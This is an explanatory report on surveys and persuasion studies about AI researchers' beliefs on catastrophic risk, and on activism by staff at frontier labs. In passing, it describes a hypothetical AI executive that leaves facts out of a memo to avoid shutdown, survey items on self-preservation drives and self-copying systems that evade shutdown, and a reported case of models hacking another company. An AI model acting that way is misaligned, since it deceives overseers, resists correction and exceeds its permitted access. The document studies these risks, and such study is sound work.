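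The 3 per cent figure depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. The team used separate categories for alignment and control (whether AI systems follow human values and stay under human control), at 4 per cent, and for people losing their power to act, at 1 per cent. Adding these to existential risk still gives a small minority, at most 8.4 per cent. The true share may be lower because one answer could fall into several categories.

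O'Donovan's team criticised Grace's survey for treating researchers as able to foresee the future, which hides how uncertain and divided they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objected to the framing, and relayed the complaint that a focus on extinction draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. The open question, by contrast, can understate concern about extinction. A researcher who puts extinction at 10 per cent, but is certain that fake videos will damage elections, may well name the videos. Similarly, 83 per cent of Grace's respondents considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals.

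In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87 per cent of researchers thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the British public in an earlier official poll. Researchers and the public chose the same three leading harms (disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime). Researchers in companies were more likely than those elsewhere to say the public worries too much. A campaigner who tells researchers only that AI is dangerous will therefore mostly reach people who have already weighed some dangers against benefits they rate highly.

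### Whether they want to slow down

Researchers who believe the risk is serious do not always want AI development to slow down. Grace's team asked in 2024 which global pace of development would make researchers most optimistic about the next five years. Faster and slower development each drew 34 per cent, while 29 per cent preferred the current pace. Since 51 per cent gave catastrophe at least a 10 per cent chance, and if the groups answering the two questions were alike, at least a sixth of researchers saw that much risk but did not choose a slower pace. Extra safety research was far more popular, with 72 per cent in favour, perhaps because it need not delay anyone's work.

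A newer poll found more support for restraint. Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 39.2 per cent wanted the most advanced AI to develop more slowly and another 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

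These figures are not enough to show that opinion changed after 2024. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and Playtech doesn't report a response rate or indicate that Cybernews chose people at random. The two polls also used different questions, and Cybernews ran its poll a month after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, when warnings from AI staff were still in the news.

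### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind researchers' disagreement, which these figures don't explain. P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and some professional contacts. He also invited fellows of ERA, a Cambridge AI safety programme that supported his study, who made up most of the safety researchers in the sample. In all, 111 people responded.

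Field asked respondents to rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with nine statements based on objections that researchers had raised in earlier interviews. The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that catastrophic risk is overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted more caution.

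| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
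| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The groups differ little on whether such systems will try to preserve themselves, but a great deal on whether people could still turn them off. An argument about whether people could turn AGI off might therefore address the disagreement more directly than another argument about self-preservation. Safety researchers rejected the idea that safety work wastes time, and people in industry rejected it even more firmly. However, the averages imply that only seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry answered these questions, so one or two unusual respondents could have changed the pattern.

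The abstract's leading result is that 78 per cent of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's table has 77). Yet 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The first statement is easy to agree with, even for someone who believes that colleagues already worry too much.

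Field also found that many experts did not know AI safety terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. For example, a system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to sell shoes would both do better if nobody switched them off and if they had more computing power. According to the abstract, 21 per cent of the experts had heard of the term, but the detailed results show that this figure covers only those who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

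Respondents who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Only 15 per cent of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. The link is fairly weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other.

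### What causes what

Field suggests that some researchers are sceptical because they have not encountered the arguments. If so, a funder should pay for tutorials, conference talks and textbook chapters that explain the arguments to working machine-learning researchers. But the correlation between scepticism and unfamiliarity with the arguments would also appear if researchers who aren't worried never bother to read about safety. In that case, few of them would attend tutorials, and the funder would do better to pay for something they would notice in their ordinary work, such as an experiment in which a current model resists shutdown.

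The correlation would also appear if worried people simply moved into safety work and learned the terms there. Imagine 100 researchers, 20 of them worried from the start. Fifteen of the worried ones take safety jobs and learn the vocabulary, and eight of the other 80 learn it some other way. Now 65 per cent of those who know the vocabulary are worried, against 6 per cent of those who don't, although learning it changed nobody's mind. This explanation may apply to Field's sample, since most of its safety researchers came from a fellowship that people presumably apply to because they already care about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports similar self-selection. People who came to an event about AI risk at Harvard put the chance of catastrophe at around 50 per cent before it began, ten times the median among researchers in 2023.

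A funder who accepts the selection account should spend on fellowships and salaries, and judge them by how much useful safety work follows. The graduates' opinions would be a poor measure, because most graduates already held them on arrival. A possible drawback of such spending is that if worried researchers leave ordinary development teams for safety teams, the people who remain will be less worried on average.

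Expecting very powerful AI could also lead people both to worry about it and to read more about it. O'Donovan's team found that researchers who think AGI is inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent, against 1 per cent of those who don't). But they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Outreach that convinces sceptics that AGI is coming could therefore make them enthusiastic as easily as worried.

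Random assignment can separate these explanations, and Field ran a small trial using it. He gave each respondent one of four texts: a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a general warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field takes this as a sign of settled worldviews. But only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. A few minutes' reading is also a weak test of whether learning the subject properly would change someone's mind.

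### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, became much more worried about AI in 2023. When Hinton left Google that May, he told the New York Times that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He mostly attributed this change to what recent models could do, such as explaining why a joke is funny. He also argued that identical copies of a digital system can each learn something different and share it instantly, which human brains can't do.

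Bengio also cited capabilities. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he had shortened his estimate of the time to human-level AI from between a few decades and a century to between a few years and a few decades. He already knew the argument about control, having publicly praised Russell's 2019 book on the subject, but he seems to have found it more convincing only once human-level AI looked close. He spoke more openly than Hinton about his feelings. He told the BBC that he felt lost, and wrote that August that such ideas are hard to accept because they make researchers question the value of their own work.

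That is close to a description of motivated reasoning by someone who thinks he overcame it. But people often don't know what changed their minds, and they tend to choose the reasons that sound best. A scientist is more likely to credit evidence than a friend's influence or fear for his family, and these two scientists had been friends and collaborators for decades. Hinton's circumstances also changed when he left Google, which he said he did so that he could speak freely. LeCun saw the same models, and Field cites him as someone who puts the risk at effectively zero, so new capabilities can't be the whole explanation. Two famous converts also can't show how often researchers convert, because those who considered the arguments and stayed calm have no change of mind to describe.

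Hinton was still concerned in 2026, when he told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*.

### Staff at frontier companies

Staff at frontier AI companies have the most direct influence over advanced AI, but they are largely missing from these surveys, and none of the surveys represents them accurately. Grace's team thinks its 2024 sample probably included too few frontier company researchers, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences from which the team drew names. None of the surveys' published results show what respondents would give up for safety.

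Insiders such as Coxon have made claims about what their colleagues believe. Evan Hubinger backed him, saying "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Nobody has surveyed a random sample of their colleagues to check whether they agree.

Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with 22 people. It had released 12 of the interviews when SMARTmania published *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. All 12 interviewees were current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced it. His colleague Mary Phuong advised viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays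 her. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams are over-represented.

Insiders' estimates are hard to compare. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50 per cent without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 per cent within three years, but only if governments don't regulate and companies don't slow down together. Someone who expected a slowdown could accept Williams's figure and still give a low overall estimate.

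A useful survey would start from complete staff lists. At a company of Anthropic's size, a random sample of about 360 people would give a margin of error of five percentage points if all of them replied. An outside body would have to hold the answers so that no employer could trace them. The survey would need to ask about the risk of one defined outcome by one date, with and without a coordinated slowdown. It should also ask how much respondents think the risk would fall if they resigned, if their company stopped alone, or if every frontier company stopped.

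Survey questions about what researchers would give up for safety should specify the loss. "Would you support a six-month halt to training if it cut the value of your unvested shares by a quarter?" is harder to answer without thinking than "Do you support a pause?" Randomly varying the size of the loss and whether rivals would also stop would make it possible to estimate how quickly support falls as the loss grows and how much it depends on rivals stopping too.

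Those running the survey would also have to record each person's equity and vesting date, and question the same people again a year later, including those who had left. Comparing the two rounds could reveal motivated reasoning if estimates of the danger fell mainly among those whose shares had gained the most. The answers would still show only what people say they would give up. To get closer to what they would actually give up, the survey could offer them a real choice, such as a binding pledge to give up part of next year's bonus if enough colleagues also signed.

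## Studies that tried to change minds by argument

The texts in Field's trial took a few minutes to read and hardly changed anyone's view. A long conversation might change more minds. In February and March 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates talked with 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and presented two arguments for catastrophic risk. That summer, Gates wrote to most of them to ask whether the conversation had made a difference.

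### Interviews with 97 researchers

Gates picked 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or to ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, according to *Interviews*, the project's website. The other five came from recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which presents 11 of the conversations, explains that Gates approached people by cold email and paid them. People who already found the subject interesting were probably more likely to accept. Thirty-eight of the 97 were doctoral students and only 21 worked purely in industry, so few of them can have been in a position to delay a product or halt a training run.

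Gates illustrated both arguments with an imaginary AI chief executive. The first argument is the alignment problem. The AI's owners tell it to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or causing side effects, but they can't express all of those wishes mathematically. A highly intelligent system may then pursue something slightly different from what they meant, which could be dangerous. The second argument, about instrumental incentives, rests on instrumental convergence. The AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. It needs their approval and they want a one-page memo, so it leaves out whatever might make them refuse.

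Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid and 58 called it invalid at some point in the conversation, so at least 18 did both. The published analysis counted everyone who did both as agreeing. The argument about instrumental incentives persuaded 55 of 91 people.

Many doubters thought that engineers would solve the alignment problem in their normal work, or that testing would catch any faults before release. Others said that nobody would give a system such a badly designed goal, or that humans are imperfectly aligned too. They often replied to the second argument that people or other AI systems would supervise the machine. Seventeen people considered misuse a bigger problem. Several of these objections are predictions about what engineers will do, so evidence that testing had missed a dangerous fault would answer them better than repeating the argument.

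On 29 July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51 per cent) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Twelve (15 per cent) said it had caused them to take new action in their work.

Both percentages are hard to interpret without a control group. If 20% of researchers had also reported a lasting effect after an hour's conversation about some other technical subject, the arguments about risk would account for only about 31 of the 51 percentage points. Events between the interviews and the email could also have affected the answers. For example, OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 that April, and a researcher impressed by it might have attributed some of its effect to the interview.

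The figures are also self-reported, and respondents were replying to the person who had interviewed them, so some may have said yes out of politeness. The question didn't ask which way their beliefs had changed. Of the 47 respondents who had accepted the alignment argument, 45 per cent reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 per cent of the other 35. Perhaps the doubters had more room to become worried, but some may have just found the conversation interesting or come away with firmer objections.

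During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people asked (41 per cent) said they had changed their minds about something, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to say yes. If none of the 39 people who weren't asked had changed their minds, the share would fall to 25 per cent. Selective questioning didn't affect the follow-up figures, because all 86 people received the same questions.

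### Who was receptive

Researchers who expected AI to match people across all jobs one day were more likely to accept the arguments, and Gates concluded that this expectation is close to a precondition for worrying about the risk. People who had already heard of AI safety also agreed somewhat more often, as in Field's survey. So did researchers at higher-ranked universities and the most cited researchers. Specialists in reinforcement learning, who train systems by rewarding them, tended to be more sympathetic than those in computer vision. But the analysis tested many relationships on fewer than a hundred people without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these patterns probably arose by chance.

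The best predictor of whether someone would report a lasting belief change or a new action months later was whether they said during the interview that they had changed their mind. Their expectations about future AI and their sympathy for the arguments did not predict this. Among those who answered the follow-up, 19 had said in the interview that they had not changed their minds, and none of them reported taking new action.

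Stated interest in the work was a poor guide to action. Thirteen people told Gates they might be interested in alignment research. Eleven of them answered the follow-up, and none reported a new action, while a quarter of the 28 who had said they weren't interested did. Both groups are tiny. The interested researchers mostly said they would first need to learn more, or have a specific research question or some incentive. Many of those who declined said they had other priorities and skills. In terms of the decision rule, they were describing C, the cost to their careers, which the interviews did not lower.

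Gates later founded a non-profit, Arkose, which held calls with 311 experienced machine-learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average and covered catastrophic risk, research directions close to the person's expertise, and job and funding opportunities. Straight afterwards, 52 per cent of participants gave feedback, and 78 per cent of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Because the rest gave no feedback, the share among all participants could be anywhere from 41 to 89 per cent.

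Speeding up researchers' involvement is also a modest effect to claim. Arkose considered one to three months a great outcome for a senior researcher, which suggests that some of these people were already entering the field. Only 2.3 per cent of those it emailed responded, and they were probably more open to the subject than the rest. Arkose closed for lack of funding.

### What researchers like to read

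In a small pilot study, about 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. They rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Essays by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt scored highest on all three. A talk by Gates about researchers' views and an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman came next. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard did poorly, and a talk on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did worst.

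The readers wanted empirical evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. These preferences would help someone choose a text that researchers will finish, but the study didn't measure whether any text changed anyone's estimate of risk. Someone who has worried about AI for years can give an essay 7 out of 7 for agreement without learning anything from it. Everyone also went through the material in the same order, so an item's position may have affected its ratings.

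A reader of the results pointed out that the two least popular pieces were perhaps the most direct about extinction. If so, researchers may have liked the others partly because they were less demanding, and a campaigner who chose texts by popularity would promote milder claims. For example, 60 of every 100 researchers might finish a gentle essay that raises their estimate of the risk by one point on average, while 20 might finish a blunt one that raises it by five. The blunt essay would change beliefs more in total (100 points against 60), but it might also put the other 80 people off the subject. Only an experiment that measured beliefs and included those who stopped reading could show which is better.

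### Counterarguments and expert opinion

Polls of the public show that ratings of how compelling an argument is can be a poor guide to how much it changes minds. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four quick polls of about 570 Americans. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated again. One argument was a control, which presented AI's possible contribution to music production as a threat to humanity. It ranked third for how compelling it seemed but third from last for how much it raised estimates.

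Counterarguments made more difference than the arguments. At first, AI Impacts listed objections under each argument, and of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk and seven raised it. In the main poll of 500 people, which had no counterarguments, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If everyone who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap at least this large between the two groups would still appear roughly one time in 15.

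AI developers hear objections to these arguments from colleagues every week, so an argument that persuades someone reading alone may stop working, or backfire, once that person discusses it at work. A reader of the poll suggested following each objection with a reply, which would at least test the argument on people who have also heard objections to it.

The appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although campaigners use it often. Respondents read that experts see a substantial chance of extinction, such as 5 per cent, but their own estimates already averaged 24 per cent (the median was 11), so some may have moved down towards the experts. The same argument might raise the estimates of researchers who start at 1 per cent or less. Each argument had only about 45 readers in the main poll, and AI Impacts calls the exercise "small and scrappy", so the ranking could easily change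 in a larger test.

### Newcomers and experts at Harvard

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before a short audience Q&A. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

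| How much people had heard of the arguments | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, and none of the ten self-described experts moved up. If experts had been as likely to move up as newcomers, the probability of that result would be only about 1 in 10,000, so chance can't easily explain the difference between the two groups. But if experts had been as likely to move up as people who had heard a great deal, the probability would be about 8 per cent, so the study doesn't show that experts differ from that group. The experts weren't necessarily AI researchers either. They were rating how much they knew about the arguments for risk, so an activist could truthfully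 have chosen "expert level".

People answered the question about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard several surprising arguments might have concluded that they had known only "a little" beforehand, which alone would make newcomers look more persuadable. Soares was also one of the study's two authors, so an advocate helped evaluate his own talk. The limitations section lists social pressure to report a higher risk as a possible influence on the answers. Nobody measured whether the change lasted after the event, and the comparison leaves out about half of the roughly 180 people in the hall.

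### Forecasters who argued for weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists debated with superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent on average, and superforecasters at 0.38 per cent. The groups' views converged little despite extensive discussion, though both thought powerful AI about 90 per cent likely by 2100.

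In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent a median of 80 hours on the project, while the 11 concerned participants, all specialists, spent a median of 31 hours.

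| Median estimate of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the two groups shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The sceptics' arguments may have had little to do with this, since many participants gave other reasons for changing their estimates. People chosen for extreme opinions also tend to give less extreme answers when asked a second time. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments can't explain why the groups still disagreed.

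The two groups started from different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics expected it to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned participants pointed out that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals disappeared. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. The groups' estimates of the chance of some severe outcome within the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or well-being, were much closer, at 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045.

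The participants also looked for cruxes, questions about the near future whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group that evaluates AI models would find a system able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that such demonstrations would shift their views, which theory had not done. Gates's interviewees had also asked for examples from current systems, and the readers in the pilot had asked for empirical evidence. A campaigner who wants to reach sceptical specialists should probably spend more on experiments than on essays. But people who say that evidence would change their minds may not change them when they see it, and the institute expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

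Both groups also found it highly informative to know whether their peers would change their estimates. That could be a sensible response to what their peers know, or conformity. Either way, a respected colleague who becomes worried may influence a research team more than an outsider with the same arguments. Developers might be harder to persuade than these forecasters, if only because none of the forecasters stood to lose unvested shares by changing their minds.

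### Persuasion by AI systems

Better persuaders might succeed where forecasters and campaigners have struggled. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with members of the public, professional fundraisers and champion debaters. In the experiments on opinions, people recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned partner, either a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that chatted about something neutral. Compared with the neutral chat, AI persuaders raised agreement by about 13 points and champion debaters by 8.3, even though the debaters had picked the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

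The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they supplied. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted them to human speed and message length, the systems made only about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

The word "expert" here describes the persuaders. The people they tried to persuade were paid volunteers from the general public, and none of the issues was AI risk. The volunteers could hardly tell inaccurate claims from accurate ones, and both kinds persuaded them about equally well. A machine-learning specialist could check many claims about machine learning, so a large number of them might impress her less. The AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less), but even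 the better informed were probably far from specialists.

Campaigners who care about honest persuasion should hesitate to copy the method. If false claims work as well as true ones, persuading someone doesn't show that they understand the issue better. The participants also didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and found that most of the effect had disappeared. The AI persuaders' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Gates followed up after a similar delay but asked people whether their beliefs had changed instead of measuring the beliefs. The steep decline in Hackenburg's experiment is a reason to suspect that some of the 51 per cent who reported a lasting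 effect to Gates had moved back towards their earlier views.

### From changed beliefs to changed work

At least 30 of the 42 people who reported a lasting effect on their beliefs had done nothing new at work, since only 12 people told Gates about new actions. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier evidence that a conversation's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at producing political action. In their own experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI persuader raised donations by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. When people received a new bonus four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. A researcher who moves into safety work has much more at stake and must keep choosing that work every day.

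A better trial would randomly assign machine-learning researchers and engineers to an hour's conversation about either catastrophic risk, with objections and replies, or an unrelated technical subject. It would also offer half of each group a specific safety project close to their current work, with three months' funding. This would separate the effect of the argument from the effect of having to give up less to work on safety.

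| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The argument changes beliefs, but work changes only when people also receive the offer | Persuasion works, but cost stands in the way |
| The offer changes work whether or not people hear the argument | Money and a suitable project matter more than beliefs |
| The argument changes beliefs and work without the offer | Persuasion is enough for some people |
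| The argument changes beliefs for a week but not for a year | One conversation is too little |

Everyone would estimate the probability of the same defined catastrophe before the conversation, then a week and a year after it. The format would stay the same each time because it strongly affects the answers. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, and about 750,000 times lower when they answered as "1 in X".

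Assessors would look for changes in participants' work by comparing their papers, public code and job changes over the following year, without knowing which conversation each person had had. Participants could also choose at the end between $1,000 in cash and a larger sum reserved for safety research.

If 5 per cent of people would change their work anyway and the argument raised this to 15 per cent, the trial would need about 280 people, half of whom heard the argument, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether the offer makes the argument more effective would take several times as many. Arkose put the cost of its calls at about $1,000 each in a funding application on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects. At that price, 280 conversations would cost about $280,000, not including the cost of the safety projects.

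Recruitment could be harder than fundraising. At Arkose's response rate of 2.3 per cent, finding 280 participants would take about 12,000 invitations. If the argument raised the share only from 10 to 15 per cent, the trial would need nearly 1,400 people and about 60,000 invitations, three times as many as Grace's team sent for its 2024 survey. Payment would help, but might not bring in staff at frontier companies, whose employers might forbid them to discuss their work. The companies could solve much of this by letting an outside body run the trial during working hours. That body would have to assign whole teams to one conversation or the other, because colleagues who sit together would otherwise pass the arguments on to each other.

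## What individual employees have given up

Employees of AI companies have signed letters, pressed their managers, organised with staff at rival companies and resigned. A few have given up shares. Many more have made small sacrifices than large ones, and some sacrifices that looked large were very small at the time.

### Signing a letter

In late July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI may soon automate AI research, and that systems could then improve too fast for people to understand or control them. They added that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole field deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

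Nobody who signed the open letter promised to stop or delay anything. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the signatories for asking only for preparation, because people could then sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down. But this makes it hard to tell what any one signatory believes. Vie McCoy, then at OpenAI, signed while "not in favor of stopping". Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, called the race deadly and said survival depended on slowing it together. Nate Soares complained that readers could take the phrase "emerging risks" to mean escaped models that hack companies, when signatories meant the end of humanity.

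The letter had 1,224 signatures the day after publication, more than a month before the public alarm of September. That was about 88 per cent of the 1,386 it had by early October, according to a post by Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Andrew Trask estimated each company's share on the evening of 28 July.

| Company | Signatories | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share |
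|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn's employee counts can include contractors and former employees. Trask counted signatories by searching the letter's web page for company names, so anyone who also left a comment could be counted twice. Wang guessed that 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier company staff had signed. With 1,386 signatures, that implies a workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000, but Trask found more than 26,000 people at just three companies. Wang may have meant only technical staff. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, so many other employees may never have received an invitation.

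Signing carried especially little risk at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies endorsed the letter, and the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Employees who signed early may not have known that their company would approve, but those who signed later were agreeing with its leadership. Google's lower share may mean that signing felt riskier there, or that its staff were less worried or harder to reach. Mowshowitz found staff of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, conspicuously absent. The letter therefore provides the least information about companies where signing may have been riskiest.

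Signing a letter can be useful even when the signer gives up little. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Each signatory can now see that hundreds of people at rival companies have the same concern. In the model by Askell and colleagues, this raises *t*, the probability a company assigns to its rival cooperating.

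### Google and Project Maven

Google employees risked more in 2018, because they opposed a contract their managers wanted to keep. Google was supplying Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to recognise objects in drone footage. In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. More than 4,000 eventually signed, about 5 per cent of the workforce, and around a dozen people resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

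The staff won most of what they had asked for, but the concession cost Google little. According to emails obtained by The Intercept, managers hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year, about 0.2 per cent of Google's revenue at the time. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors.

Google's later conduct suggests that the protest changed its incentives more than its executives' beliefs. In 2024 it fired US employees who protested its cloud contract with the Israeli government. It dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025 and announced a classified Pentagon contract in April 2026, according to HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. These campaigns were about military use. Asking a frontier company to halt training of its next model would threaten far more of its income than the Maven protest did.

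### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees threatened to leave, though not over safety. The board had dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, the employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, with a mostly new board.

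The signatories risked little by leaving, because Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who wanted one. Accepting the board's decision could have lost them a lot of money. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Many employees no doubt admired Altman or thought the board had behaved badly, but signing the letter would have been a sensible way to protect their money even if they hadn't. The letter therefore can't show how much they cared about Altman or the board's conduct.

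It does show how much power a united staff has. The directors had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but a company with no employees would have been worth little. A similar threat in support of a training halt would probably attract fewer signatures, because the halt would reduce the value of the signers' shares.

### Organising in 2026

Staff began to organise across companies in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, according to The Irish Times. One result was the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". In September, staff pressed for a pause after Jacob Coxon resigned, and Amodei published an essay that week calling for a slower pace. The staff pressure was only one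 of several possible reasons for the essay.

The disagreement continued into November. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* relays an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. According to Axios, researchers and executives were divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models. Some researchers wanted to pause training, and several doubted that their managers took safety seriously.

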